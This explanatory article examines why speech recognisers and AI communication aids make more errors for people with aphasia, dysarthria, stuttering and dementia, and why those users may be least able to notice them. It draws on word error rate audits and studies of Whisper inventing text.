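# Why AI systems fail most for the users least able to detect the failure

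## Errors, detection and correction: the parts of the problem

AI systems that transcribe speech, answer questions or describe pictures make more mistakes for some people than for others. Those people are often atypical users, meaning people whose speech, writing, images or interpretation differ systematically from what developers mostly trained and tested a system on. The term describes how well a system fits a person, not the person's worth. Some users notice a mistake and get it corrected, and some do not. Oversight here means checking what a system produces and having its errors corrected, whether the user, the provider or a third party does it.

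Suppose a stroke has left a man with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. He dictates "pick the bread and peanut butter" in a message to his wife about lunch. His phone shows "Take the bread and add butter", which is nearly right, but then adds "In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter." He can read only a few words at a time, so he picks out "bread" and "butter", both of which he said, and sends the message.

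The man is imaginary, but his transcript and reading level come from published studies. Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, produced the transcript in April 2023 by running a recording of just those six words through Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. Mao, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Design Probes for AI-Driven AAC*, interviewed a 46-year-old with aphasia who rated his speech at "some phrases" and his reading at "a few words".

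### The systems

A speech recogniser converts a recording into text. Older designs combined an acoustic model for the sounds with a separate language model for likely sequences of words, but most advanced recognisers now use a single model. OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of speech (*Calm-Whisper*, 2025), and the model produces its transcript piece by piece, computing each piece from the audio and the text so far. The output therefore tends to read smoothly even where the audio contains little information, and it sometimes includes a hallucination, which is fluent output with no basis in the input. Such systems are improving quickly, but *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech* (Nguyen, Dinh and Phan, 2026) starts from the observation that recognition still works poorly for many people with conditions such as Parkinson's disease, cerebral palsy or stroke.

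A language model is a system trained to predict which words are likely to follow a given text. Chatbots run on such models, and so do some newer communication aids (tools that supplement or replace speech, from picture boards to speech-generating apps). In one prototype that Mao and colleagues tested, the user chooses whether to make a request, ask a question or state a fact, supplies two to four keywords, and gets three sentences to choose from. An error here is harder to identify than an error in a transcript, because there is no recording to compare the sentence with. The sentence is wrong if it is not what the user meant, and the user may be the only one who knows that.

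### Four conditions

Aphasia is a language disorder that can impair speaking, writing, reading and understanding speech, each to a different degree, according to *Aphasia*, a clinical guide from the American Speech-Language-Hearing Association (ASHA). Someone with aphasia may struggle to find a common word, say "table" for "bed", or talk fluently in sentences that carry no meaning. The guide lists lack of awareness of errors among the possible signs, and notes that aphasia does not imply a loss of other mental abilities. ASHA reports that between 2 and 4 million people in the United States have aphasia and that 100,000 to 180,000 acquire it each year. Some recover early. According to the National Aphasia Association, 38% of people who have a stroke have aphasia at the time, and 25% of survivors still have it three months later. The total is still likely to grow as the population ages, and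 *Projected Poststroke Aphasia Prevalence by 2050* (Bhattarai and Mohapatra, 2026) projects that US cases after stroke will nearly double by mid-century.

Dysarthria affects control of the muscles used for speaking, making speech slurred, slow, weak or uneven. Language is often intact, so a person with dysarthria alone may be very hard for software to transcribe but fully able to read the transcript. There is no good single figure for how common dysarthria is, because it accompanies many different diseases. ASHA's *Dysarthria in Adults* gives estimates of 44% to 88% for people with Parkinson's disease, 40% to 51% for those with multiple sclerosis and 22% to 58% for those with acute stroke. Strokes can cause both dysarthria and aphasia, and some people, including one of Mao and colleagues' participants, have both.

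*What Is Voice?*, an archived health explainer, describes stuttering as an interruption in the flow of speech by repeated sounds, hesitations and prolonged sounds. *Quick Statistics About Voice, Speech, Language*, from the US National Institute on Deafness and Other Communication Disorders, reports that more than 3 million Americans stutter, about 1% of the population. Stuttering is most frequent between the ages of two and six, and up to a quarter of children who stutter continue to do so for life. Like dysarthria, it is a speech disorder and is not in itself a reason to expect trouble with reading.

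Developmental language disorder is a lifelong difficulty with understanding or using language that begins in childhood and has no known cause such as brain injury, hearing loss or intellectual disability. It is much less well known than the other three, and much more common than aphasia. NIDCD estimates that it affects about 7% of children. Estimates depend heavily on the diagnostic criteria. Those collected in *Early Screening for Developmental Language Disorder* range from 2.5% in Finland to 19.7% in Egypt, though most are around 7 to 8%. Many children with the disorder also have reading difficulties, according to *Developmental Language Disorder and Risk of Dyslexia*, which affects whether they can check machine-generated text.

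### Counting errors

The standard measure of a recogniser's accuracy is the word error rate. Someone first writes down what the speaker actually said, and the evaluator then counts the changes that separate this reference from the machine's transcript:

WER = (S + I + D) / N

Word error rate is (S + I + D) / N, where S is the number of words substituted, I the number inserted, D the number deleted, and N the number actually spoken. In the lunch message, N is 6. The recogniser substituted "take" for "pick" and "add" for "peanut", inserted the nine words of the second sentence, and deleted nothing. The word error rate is therefore (2 + 9 + 0) / 6, or about 183%. The rate can exceed 100% because a system can insert any number of words. Without the invented sentence, it would be about 33%.

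Word error rate measures the errors in a transcript when the machine produces it. How many of those errors remain depends on the detection rate, which is the share of errors the user notices, and the correction rate, which is the share of noticed errors that somebody fixes. The correction rate can be low even when the detection rate is high. The 46-year-old whom Mao and colleagues interviewed said that after repeated failures to make himself understood, he would give up or agree with something he had not meant. He was describing conversations with people, but a user can also notice a machine's error and leave it uncorrected.

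Write e for the error rate, d for the detection rate and c for the correction rate. Out of all messages, a share e contains an error. The user notices a share d of those, and a share c of the noticed ones gets fixed, so e × d × c of all messages go from wrong to right. Subtracting these from e gives the errors that remain:

remaining errors = e × (1 − d × c)

The numbers in the following table are invented. They show how the formula behaves and do not estimate anything about real users.

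| Invented user | e | d | c | Messages still wrong, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few errors, good oversight | 7% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| More errors, good oversight | 21% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 4.0 |
| Few errors, poor oversight | 7% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.3 |
| More errors, poor oversight | 21% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 15.8 |

From the top row to the bottom row, the error rate rises threefold, but the remaining errors rise almost twelvefold. The extra factor of about four comes entirely from weaker oversight. The share of errors that get fixed is the detection rate times the correction rate, so only a quarter of the errors get fixed when both rates are 0.5, and none get fixed when either rate is zero.

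The values 7% and 21% match the average word error rates that Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, found for speakers without aphasia and for speakers with non-fluent aphasia, who struggle to produce words and speak in short sentences. But those rates are per word, while the table's are per message. If errors fell independently on each word, a word error rate of 7% would put at least one error in about half of all ten-word messages, and 21% would put at least one in about nine in ten. The share of messages with errors would then differ by less than a factor of two, although the messages from speakers with aphasia would also contain more errors each. Anyone who applies the formula to real data first has to choose the unit and decide whether a harmless slip, such as "take" for "pick", counts as an error.

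The formula also assumes that only the user checks for errors, though a spouse or nurse may catch what the user misses. It gives each person a single detection rate, though how easily that person spots an error may depend a good deal on whether it is a garbled word or a fluent invented sentence.

### What the title claims

The title claims that a system has a high e for the same people who have a low d. This is a stronger claim than either saying that atypical users get more errors or saying that some users are bad at noticing them. A low c makes matters worse for anyone, but it is not part of the claim.

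Suppose one research team finds an average error rate of 21% in a group of people with aphasia, and another team finds an average detection rate of 0.5 in a similar group. These averages do not show whether the people with the most errors are also the ones who miss them. Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that half the group has an e of 30% and the other half 12%, that one half has a d of 0.1 and the other half 0.9, and that c is 0.9 for everyone. Both teams would report the same averages whether the people with the most errors are the poor detectors or the good ones. In the first case, about 27 of every 100 of their messages stay wrong, against about 2 for the rest of the group. In the second, the figures are about 6 for them and 11 for the rest.

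In general, when c is the same for everyone, the group's average of remaining errors is

mean(e) × (1 − c × mean(d)) − c × cov(e, d)

where cov(e, d) is the covariance, a measure of whether e and d rise and fall together across people. Separate studies supply the two means. The title's claim is that the covariance is negative, and a study can find that out only by measuring e and d in the same people.

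In Mao and colleagues' study, poor speech was a weak guide to poor reading, even within a single diagnosis. The eleven participants rated their own abilities, and the combinations varied widely. One woman could say only a few words but read complete sentences, while a man who could hold conversations read only some phrases. The 46-year-old had trouble with both. These are only self-ratings, and nobody measured how many errors a recogniser made for each participant or how many of those errors the participant noticed.

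Asking users how well the software works does not reveal how many errors it makes. Mei and colleagues asked seven people with aphasia, and six answered that speech recognition worked moderately or very well for them. They may be right, but users can only report the errors they notice, and the rate of those is e × d. Someone with an e of 21% and a d of 0.3 notices 6.3 errors per 100 messages, and so does someone with an e of 7% and a d of 0.9. The two could give the same survey answer even though the first has three times as many faulty messages before any correction.

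### Impairment and design

A low measured d still needs explaining, because people miss errors for different reasons. A user may be unable to read or understand the output well enough to see that it is wrong. Or the design may be at fault, because the system doesn't show the output to the user or shows it in a form that hardly anyone could check. If transcription software writes a note of a medical appointment and the patient never sees it, his d for that note is zero, however well he reads.

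An interface's design alone can make people miss many errors. In Hong and Findlater's *Identifying Speech Input Errors Through Audio-Only Interaction* (2018), participants who listened to a synthetic voice reading back a recogniser's transcript of their speech missed over 50% of the errors. *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors* (2024) notes that these participants were sighted. Short and similar-sounding words are hard to tell apart by ear, and when errors are rare, people may come to trust the recogniser and stop listening for them.

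If d is low for everyone, that is a real problem, but it does not support the title's claim, which needs d to be lower for users with high e than for the rest. To separate the causes, researchers can give the same output to people with and without the impairment, or change the display for the same person. Mao and colleagues tried something like the second method with a prototype that draws a picture of what the user has entered. A woman with aphasia, who rated herself as having no difficulty reading, said "Sunday" and the prototype drew an ice-cream sundae. She told them that without the picture she would not have realised such misunderstandings could happen.

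Both causes are often present. The 46-year-old who reads a few words reported no difficulty understanding speech. If his phone shows him a message only as text, he will miss errors both because of his aphasia and because he has to check the message in the form he is worst at. Having the message read aloud would not change his reading ability, but it might raise his d. The size of the increase is uncertain, because Hong and Findlater's participants missed many errors when listening.

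## How speech recognisers fail on atypical speech

Recognising a sentence takes three steps. Software detects where the utterance starts and ends, an encoder turns that stretch of sound into numbers, and a decoder turns the numbers into text. Atypical speech can cause errors at every step, and long pauses, repeated sounds, slurred consonants and wrong words affect different steps.

### Detecting the end of an utterance

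Voice assistants usually take silence as the sign that someone has finished speaking, and the simplest rule is to respond after a fixed timeout. The timeout has to be long enough to avoid cutting people off mid-sentence, but lengthening it makes everybody wait. *When Should a Voice Agent Speak?* (2026) measured this trade-off on Turkish speech. The median pause inside a speaker's turn lasted half a second, but the agent had to wait 1.38 seconds at the end of every turn to interrupt no more than 10% of those pauses. Adding a language model that scored whether the words so far formed a finished turn shortened the wait by only about a tenth of a second.

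Other detectors estimate the probability that the speaker has finished and stop listening once it passes a threshold. Developers usually set the threshold using speech from ordinary users. *From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement* (2023) tested a detector on recordings of people who stutter. The detector cut off 3% of utterances from the general population, but more than half of the utterances from 7 of the 41 participants who stutter.

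A detector that uses silence to judge when someone has finished speaking can mistake a block (a moment when a person who stutters cannot get a sound out) for the end of a sentence. It can make the same mistake when someone with aphasia pauses to search for a word. *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (Cohn, Lanzi and colleagues, 2026) notes that many voice interfaces accept speech only within a set window and may interrupt a slow speaker with dementia. A slurred consonant or a wrong word makes little difference to this detector. Waiting longer would help people who pause, but it would also pass more silence to the recogniser, and some recognisers handle silence badly.

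### From sound to numbers

Whisper processes audio in pieces of up to 30 seconds. It measures the energy in a set of frequency bands over 25-millisecond windows, starting a new window every 10 milliseconds (Akinrintoyo, Abdelhalim and Salomons, 2025, *WhisperD*). Each window produces one column of numbers, so a two-second pause becomes about 200 columns with no speech in them, which the encoder then processes through many layers.

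Slurred consonants cause problems at this stage because, if a speaker's "p" and "b" sound alike, the resulting numbers fit several words about equally well. A repeated fragment, such as "bur" before "bureaucratic", adds evidence for a syllable that belongs to no word. When someone with aphasia says "table" for "bed", the substitution need not cause difficulty at this stage, since the wrong word may be pronounced clearly.

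In *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026) looked for the point at which sound becomes readable as text. In two recognisers, neither of them Whisper, they skipped one encoder block at a time. Skipping a middle block changed little, but skipping the last one changed the transcript of nearly every utterance. Information about letters becomes explicit only at that last stage, so a failure there leaves the decoder with little usable information. Sayed and colleagues regard this as a precondition for invented text, not a full explanation of it.

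### Why the expected text wins

Older recognisers chose among candidate texts with Bayes' rule:

P(text | sound) ∝ P(sound | text) × P(text)

The left side is the probability that the speaker said this text, given the recording. P(sound | text) measures how well the recording fits the text, and P(text) is how likely the text was before anyone spoke. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The full rule also divides by P(sound), but that number is the same for every candidate and does not affect which one wins. For two candidates A and B, the rule gives

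P(A | sound) / P(B | sound) = [P(sound | A) / P(sound | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

Suppose a speaker says "pick the bread", but "take the bread" is ten times as common in writing (the numbers here are invented). If the speech is clear, the sound may fit "pick" fifty times better than "take", so the recogniser favours "pick" by five to one. If a slurred consonant makes the sound fit "pick" only twice as well, the recogniser favours "take" by five to one. The less the sound distinguishes the two words, the more the choice depends on which phrase is more common in writing.

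When a speaker says "table" but means "bed", the word is unlikely in context, but the recogniser usually transcribes it correctly if the speech is clear. If it writes "bed" instead, the transcript misrecords what the speaker said but happens to match what they meant.

Most recognisers now use a single model that estimates P(text | sound) directly, so there is no separate P(text) that an engineer could turn down. But a decoder that uses its own earlier output, as Whisper's does, still learns which words tend to follow which. In one recording of a person with dementia, Akinrintoyo and colleagues report that the likeliest words in Whisper's internal predictions began "Water is the picture", whereas the final transcript began "This is the picture". They attribute the change to the surrounding words.

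Text prediction seems to pull stuttered speech towards ordinary sentences, which is often what the speaker wants in dictation. *What Counts as an Error?* (Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki, 2026) tested 11 recognisers on 3,430 clips of people who stutter. It scored each transcript against the intended sentence and against everything the person said, including repetitions. Nvidia's Canary, whose decoder uses the preceding text, had an error rate of 14% against the intended sentences and 22% against the verbatim ones. An Nvidia CTC model, which predicts each piece mainly from the sound at that moment, had error rates of 27% against the intended sentences and 17% against the verbatim ones. The two models learned from largely the same data, so the difference probably comes from their design. The pattern has exceptions. Whisper also uses the preceding text, but it came third on the verbatim transcripts,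 ahead of most CTC models.

Recognisers built on large pretrained language models don't necessarily invent the most words, so strong expectations about text can't be the whole explanation. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) tested nine systems. One had no language model, three were versions of Whisper, which learns one from its training transcripts, and five used a pretrained language model as the decoder. When the researchers blanked out parts of the audio, Whisper inserted 51,797 words, 86% of them in repetition loops. The systems with pretrained language models inserted 38 times fewer, though loops reappeared in those that compress the audio heavily before it reaches the language model. The researchers conclude that the design of the audio encoder matters more than the size of the language model.

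Bayes' rule explains fairly well why speech recognisers replace unclear words with common ones, but it doesn't predict well how often a particular model will keep producing text when there is nothing to transcribe.

### What Whisper does with silence

When a recogniser hears silence, the empty transcript is one of its candidates, and a well-trained system should choose it. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026) reports that Whisper's decoder computes the probability that a segment contains no speech, and that the software by default uses a threshold of 0.6 to reject the segment. The weakness is that the same decoder produces both the text and the score meant to block it. With this filter on, the large-v3 version still produced text for 44% of a set of environmental sounds, compared with 24% for the much smaller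 "small" version.

Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, gave Whisper large-v3 301,317 files without speech and got text for 40.3% of them. "Thank you" made up a quarter of these outputs and "thanks for watching" a tenth, which suggests that the model learned them from video subtitles. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), every OpenAI version tested produced text for all 1,810 clips of silence, music or noise. Under a narrower definition of invented text, the rate for large-v3 on the silent clips was 62%. These rates depend heavily on what counts as output and on which of Whisper's safeguards the surrounding software uses.

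For people who pause while speaking, tests that add silence to speech are more relevant than tests of silence alone. Barański and colleagues took 80 clips that Whisper had transcribed correctly and added other sounds before them, after them or both. Adding one second of sound led to invented or looping text in 0.3% of cases, ten seconds in 12% and thirty seconds in 45%. Adding pure silence of various lengths did so in 17%. A short pause is therefore unlikely to cause invented text by itself, but the test did not cover pauses within a sentence, such as those of someone with aphasia.

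Ginjala and colleagues inserted silence at random points in recordings. When the silence amounted to a quarter of the clip's length, the error rate of Whisper's "small" version rose about fourfold for speakers with African accents and hardly changed for Canadians. The same silence can therefore add far more errors when the recogniser already has trouble with the speech around it.

### *Careless Whisper*

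The best-known study of invented text in transcripts of real speech is *Careless Whisper*, the source of the bread-and-butter transcript. Koenecke and colleagues used recordings from AphasiaBank, a research archive in which people with and without aphasia retell fairy tales, describe pictures and talk about their lives. They cut nearly 40 hours of speech from 437 people into 13,140 segments of about a sentence each, 5,335 from speakers with aphasia and 7,805 from speakers without it. They sent every segment to OpenAI's Whisper service twice, in April and May 2023.

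Running the audio twice let the researchers find inventions without reading every transcript. Ordinary transcription tends to stay the same between runs, while invented text often changes. In the lunch message, only the invented sentence changed, with the second run replacing the mixing bowl with sticks dipped in egg wash. The researchers selected segments where the two transcripts differed by several words and Whisper's version was longer than what the person had said. They checked these by hand and confirmed inventions in 187 of them.

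This method undercounts inventions because it missed any that came out the same both times, as stock phrases like "thank you" seem especially likely to do. The researchers also left out text in other languages, because they could not easily tell which of it was invented.

The 187 segments are 1.4% of the total. The paper also gives 1.4% as the share of transcriptions, but 312 of the 26,280 transcriptions across the two runs (1.2%) contained an invention. The researchers classed 38% of these as harmful. Of the 312, about 19% contained violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes, 13% invented names, relationships or illnesses, and 8% imitated an authority such as a video presenter or pointed to a website. One speaker described a boy who was going to take an umbrella, and the transcript continued with a "terror knife" and people he had killed.

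Invented text appeared in 1.7% of segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of those from controls. When the researchers compared speakers of similar age, sex, race and education, the rates were 1.8% and about 1.2%. The gap is statistically significant but not large.

Koenecke and colleagues suspected that pauses lead speech recognisers to invent text. On average, 41% of a segment from a speaker with aphasia contained no detectable voice, compared with 15% for controls. Within each group, though, segments with invented text had only a slightly larger silent share than the others. The averages were 42.4% and 40.6% for speakers with aphasia, and 16.2% and 15.4% for controls.

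In a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of an invention while holding the others fixed, a larger silent share and a larger number of words both raised the odds. By a rough calculation from the coefficients, moving from a silent share of 15% to one of 41% multiplies the odds by about 1.28. But speakers with aphasia also said fewer words per segment, 12 against 16, which multiplies the odds by about 0.80 and almost cancels the first effect. Having aphasia has a separate effect, which multiplies the odds by about 1.44. This effect falls short of conventional significance in the main regression but reaches it in five of the six alternative versions in the paper's appendix. Pauses seem to contribute, but something else about aphasic speech, which the study does not identify, probably matters too.

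In December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, the researchers reran the 187 segments and only 12 still produced inventions. Some drop was expected, because the segments had been chosen for having failed and inventions vary from run to run. But the published totals imply that 125 of the 187 had failed in both earlier runs, so chance cannot explain most of the improvement. Nine of the 12 remaining failures came from speakers with aphasia, although speakers with and without aphasia had contributed almost equally to the 187. In a random sample of 250 segments, the new version produced one further invention, again for a speaker with aphasia.

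### Inventions in other systems

Koenecke and colleagues also ran the 187 segments through products from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI, and found no comparable invented text. They concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time. However, the test favoured the other products because it used only segments on which Whisper had failed, and they might have failed on different ones.

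Speech recognisers other than Whisper also invent text. For *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) had people listen to recordings of company earnings calls and mark any transcribed words with no counterpart in the sound. All seven recognisers in the study invented text. The three Nvidia models did so on 30% to 34% of the clips, compared with 24% for Whisper large-v3. These rates don't measure how often recognisers invent text in everyday use, because the researchers deliberately picked clips on which the recognisers disagreed.

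*Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, September 2025) tested eight commercial services on speech from people with dysarthria. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash once returned about 4,019 words of repetition for an eight-word sentence. When given no instructions, OpenAI's GPT-4o returned fluent text in another language for 38 of 284 utterances from the most severely affected speakers, including one in what looks like Welsh.

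Neither study covers Amazon, Microsoft or Rev AI, so the earlier result may still hold for them. *Evaluating Speech-to-Text Systems with PennSound* (Wright, Liberman and colleagues, 2025) included all three in a comparison on poetry readings and discussions. Rev AI had the lowest error rate, and Whisper was the best open-source system when it did not hallucinate.

### What the speaker can see

These failures reach the speaker in four forms, which differ in how easy they are to notice.

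Cut-off speech is usually the easiest failure for users to notice, because the assistant answers before they have finished speaking. In the survey for *From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement*, most respondents who stutter reported it as a key problem.

Substituted words are the most common error when recognisers transcribe severely dysarthric speech, making up between 58% and 74% of errors in every service that Alsayegh and Masood tested. Some are easy to spot, such as "orchestra violence", an example from Koenecke and colleagues that any reader can trace back to violins. Others make sense as they stand. In the stuttering test, Canary turned "to callier center" into "to calgary center", a mistake that only someone who knew where the speaker was going would see.

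Silent deletion leaves even less to notice. One speaker with severe dysarthria read out "The misguided souls have lost their way", and GPT-4o returned "The soldiers have lost." The sentence is grammatical and has no gap in it. To find the missing words, a reader has to remember the original and compare the two. (A completely blank transcript is easier to notice. Akinrintoyo and colleagues got one from Whisper when a person with dementia spoke quietly.)

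Invented sentences vary the most in how easy they are to detect. Anyone who looks at the screen will notice thousands of repeated words or a sudden switch to another language. A fluent English sentence added to an accurate one is harder to notice. Speakers can tell that they didn't say it if they can read it and remember what they said. A nurse or clerk who reads the transcript later has no memory of what was said and no reason to doubt the added sentence.

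A recogniser whose decoder relies on expected text may make fewer errors overall, but the remaining ones may be harder to notice. In the formula for remaining errors, both e and d would be lower. Toyin and colleagues print two transcripts of a person who stuttered while saying "I had therapy". The CTC model's version ends "they they a rapi", which is obviously wrong. Canary's version is also wrong but contains only real words: "I had the tape, the tape, the repeat."

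### Error rates for dysarthria, stuttering and dementia

Moure, Pokel and colleagues (2026) report the largest recent test on dysarthric speech in *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition*. They ran 25 systems on 11,218 recordings from the Speech Accessibility Project. Clinicians had rated the recordings for severity, with 1 in the normal range. The table compares some of their results with those for other conditions. All the systems were tested as their developers supplied them, without extra training on atypical speech.

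| Speech and recordings | System | Severity | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dysarthria, Speech Accessibility Project (Moure and colleagues) | Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | rated 1 / 2 / 3 / 4 | 4% / 11% / 36% / 48% |
| Same recordings | Whisper large-v3 | rated 1 / 2 / 3 / 4 | 5% / 13% / 36% / 48% |
| Dysarthria, TORGO (Alsayegh and Masood) | Best of eight services at each level | mild / moderate / severe | 1% / 18% / 52% |
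| Same recordings | Worst of eight services at each level | mild / moderate / severe | 8% / 32% / 69% |
| Stuttering, FluencyBank (Toyin and colleagues) | Canary-1B-v2 | not separated | 14% intended, 22% verbatim |
| Same recordings | Whisper large-v3 | not separated | 16% intended, 25% verbatim |
| Dementia, DementiaBank (Akinrintoyo and colleagues) | Whisper small / medium | not separated | 48% / 39% |

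The rows are not comparable with one another because the tasks, recording conditions and scoring differ. Within a row, severity affects the error rate far more than the choice of system does. Qwen3-ASR and Whisper are never more than two points apart in the table, but the error rate of each rises about tenfold between the mildest level and the fourth. Diagnosis also matters, as Qwen3-ASR's error rate was 7% for people with Parkinson's disease and 33% for those with cerebral palsy. Moure and colleagues' sample consists mostly of mild cases, with only 142 recordings at level 4 and 10 at level 5, so Qwen3-ASR's overall average of 13% is a poor guide to how it performs for the people who have the most trouble.

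TORGO has only eight speakers, four of them severely affected. Averaged over all eight services, one of those four had an error rate of 49% and another had 78%. Results also varied from sentence to sentence. For severe dysarthria, about 10% of transcripts were perfect, and 28% had at least as many errors as the sentence had words. Someone in this group therefore cannot assume that a system that transcribed one sentence correctly will get the next one right.

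For stuttered speech, Toyin and colleagues found the lowest error rates for prolonged sounds, which still resemble the right word, and the highest for repeated parts of words and repeated groups of syllables.

The dementia figures have no control group, and they come from free speech, which is harder to transcribe than reading aloud. For comparison, Cohn and colleagues had Whisper's small and medium versions transcribe 83 older adults reading commands to Amazon's Alexa. After adjusting for age and other differences, they found an error rate about 14 percentage points higher for people with dementia than for those with normal cognition. The rate was no higher for people with mild cognitive impairment than for the controls. Loudness, voice quality and the share of pauses predicted the errors. The readers with dementia spoke more quietly and slowly than the controls, but pauses took up a smaller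 share of their recordings, so long silences are unlikely to explain the higher error rate. The study excluded people with severe impairment, several of whom could not read the commands in full.

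## How error rates are measured, and what the averages hide

The word error rates of 7% and 21% in the opening section come from an audit in which Mei and colleagues tested six commercial speech recognisers on people with and without aphasia. They used interviews from AphasiaBank, the archive also used in *Careless Whisper*, and treated each conversational turn as one segment, which gave them 4,342 segments from 321 speakers with aphasia and 1,843 from 216 speakers without it. They sent the segments to services from Amazon, AssemblyAI, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Rev AI in the first two weeks of October 2023. Google has since replaced its model twice, and OpenAI updated Whisper two months after the test, so the rates may not describe today's services.

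### Error rates by type of aphasia

In fluent aphasia, speech flows but contains wrong or made-up words. Averaged over the six services, the word error rate was 7% for controls, 13% for speakers with fluent aphasia, and 21% for speakers with non-fluent aphasia. The overall average for aphasia, 15%, hides the difference between the fluent and non-fluent groups, and error rates differ even more between individual types of aphasia.

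| Group | Fluent speech | Understands speech | Speakers | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aphasia | yes | yes | 216 | 7% |
| Anomic aphasia | yes | yes | 98 | 11.7% |
| Conduction aphasia | yes | yes | 32 | 15.9% |
| Wernicke's aphasia | yes | no | 19 | 17.8% |
| Broca's aphasia | no | yes | 89 | 21.5% |
| Global aphasia | no | no | 12 | 30.5% |

The middle columns give the textbook pattern for each type of aphasia, but individuals vary. The best service also depends on the type. Whisper came third of the six for anomic aphasia and last for global aphasia, so the most severely affected speakers could choose the wrong product if they relied on a ranking based on everyone with aphasia.

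The table gives a rough idea of whether high error rates and poor detection go together. People with global aphasia have the highest error rate and also have trouble understanding language, as the title's claim predicts. But Broca's aphasia has the second-highest rate, and people who have it usually understand speech fairly well. Wernicke's aphasia impairs understanding more than Broca's does but produces fewer recognition errors. Nobody in the audit had to spot errors in a written transcript, which is a different task from understanding speech. The figure for global aphasia also comes from only 12 people.

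For many users at the time, the real rates were probably higher than those in the table. Mei and colleagues dropped every segment that contained an unintelligible word, including made-up words that ordinary spelling cannot represent. Such words are typical of Wernicke's aphasia, so the 17.8% may be too low. The researchers also replaced two default models that did badly, but customers who kept the default settings would still have used them. Microsoft's stopped transcribing during long pauses and had an error rate of 79%, while Google's often returned nothing and had a rate of 57%.

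The averages also give long segments more weight, because they pool all of a group's words as if they came from one recording. If every segment counts equally, Whisper's rate for speakers with aphasia rises from 14% to 23%, and Rev AI's, the lowest of the six, rises from 12% to 19%. These higher figures are probably the better guide for someone who dictates short messages.

### How much of the gap is due to aphasia

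Speakers with aphasia also differed from the controls in other ways. More of them were men, for instance, and the recognisers made more errors for men. Mei and colleagues therefore matched segments from the two groups by the speaker's age, sex, race and education, and by background noise and number of words. Matching left 1,224 segments in each group and reduced the gap in error rates, which varied by service, from 6–10 percentage points to 1–5.

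Matching on word count shrinks the gap, but it also tends to remove the people with the most severe symptoms, because saying little is itself a symptom of aphasia. Only 10 of the 97 segments from people with global aphasia remained. When the researchers instead matched on age, sex, race and education, the error rates were 21% for non-fluent aphasia, 12% for fluent aphasia and 7% for controls, almost the same as without matching. Demographic differences therefore explain little of the gap, and the smaller gap after matching on word count probably reflects milder aphasia in the remaining segments.

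Pauses explain part of the higher error rate for speakers with aphasia. Silence took up 30% of the average recording from a speaker with aphasia and 18% of the average control recording. In the study's regression, that difference adds about 3 points to the error rate, and aphasia adds about 7 more when pauses, noise, length and demographics are held fixed.

### Variation within a diagnosis

Dysarthria benchmarks have a similar problem with averages. *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon et al., 2025) reports on a contest in which 22 teams built recognisers for disordered speech. People with Parkinson's disease supplied about three-quarters of the test speech, so the overall scores mostly measure how well a system recognises their speech. The organisers also gave separate results for Parkinson's and for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which destroys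 the nerve cells that control muscles. An off-the-shelf version of Whisper had an error rate of about 17% for each. The final test had too few speakers with Down syndrome, cerebral palsy or stroke for separate results, and Moure and colleagues later found very high error rates for cerebral palsy.

Even the separate average for speakers with Parkinson's hides wide variation. The winning system's error rate for this group averaged 9.6%, with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points. Error rates can't be below zero, so a spread that large means some speakers had rates far above the average.

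### Cleaning the text before scoring

Evaluators usually remove capitals and punctuation, and often fillers such as "um", from both the machine's transcript and the reference before comparing them. Mei and colleagues give the example of a speaker who began a sentence with "H- h- he he wanted to". If a recogniser writes "He wanted to", it has left out three of the six items, and its error rate is 50%. If the evaluator first deletes word fragments and repetitions from both texts, the error rate is zero.

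These choices can reverse a ranking. For speakers with aphasia, Rev AI had the highest average error rate of the six services (78%) with no cleaning, and the lowest (20%) once the researchers removed fillers. Whisper's error rate was one percentage point lower than Amazon's on uncleaned text, but one point higher with fillers removed. The paper states that Amazon also did better than Whisper under the heaviest cleaning, but the averages in its appendix are 23% for Whisper and 24% for Amazon.

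Neither a transcript of the intended words nor a verbatim one is correct for every purpose. A speech therapist, for instance, may need a verbatim transcript that keeps every repetition. Researchers rarely score speech recognisers against both. Toyin and colleagues reviewed papers from the main speech conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found only one that did.

Mei and colleagues asked six people with aphasia to choose among five versions of the same sentence. All six preferred the most heavily cleaned one, which they felt came closest to what they had meant to say. The audit's main results use that version. Some participants thought less-cleaned transcripts could be useful in speech therapy as a record of progress. Six people is a very small sample, and even if it were random, the result would be compatible with as few as 54% of people with aphasia sharing the preference.

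### Harmless slips and invented sentences

Word error rate counts every wrong word equally. Suppose a patient says "I am going to see the doctor on Friday", which is nine words. One recogniser outputs "I will see the doctor Friday". It has substituted one word and deleted three, so its error rate is 4/9, or 44%. Another gets all nine words right but adds "about the chest pain". It has inserted four words, so its error rate is also 44%, even though it has added a symptom the patient didn't mention while the first recogniser preserved the meaning.

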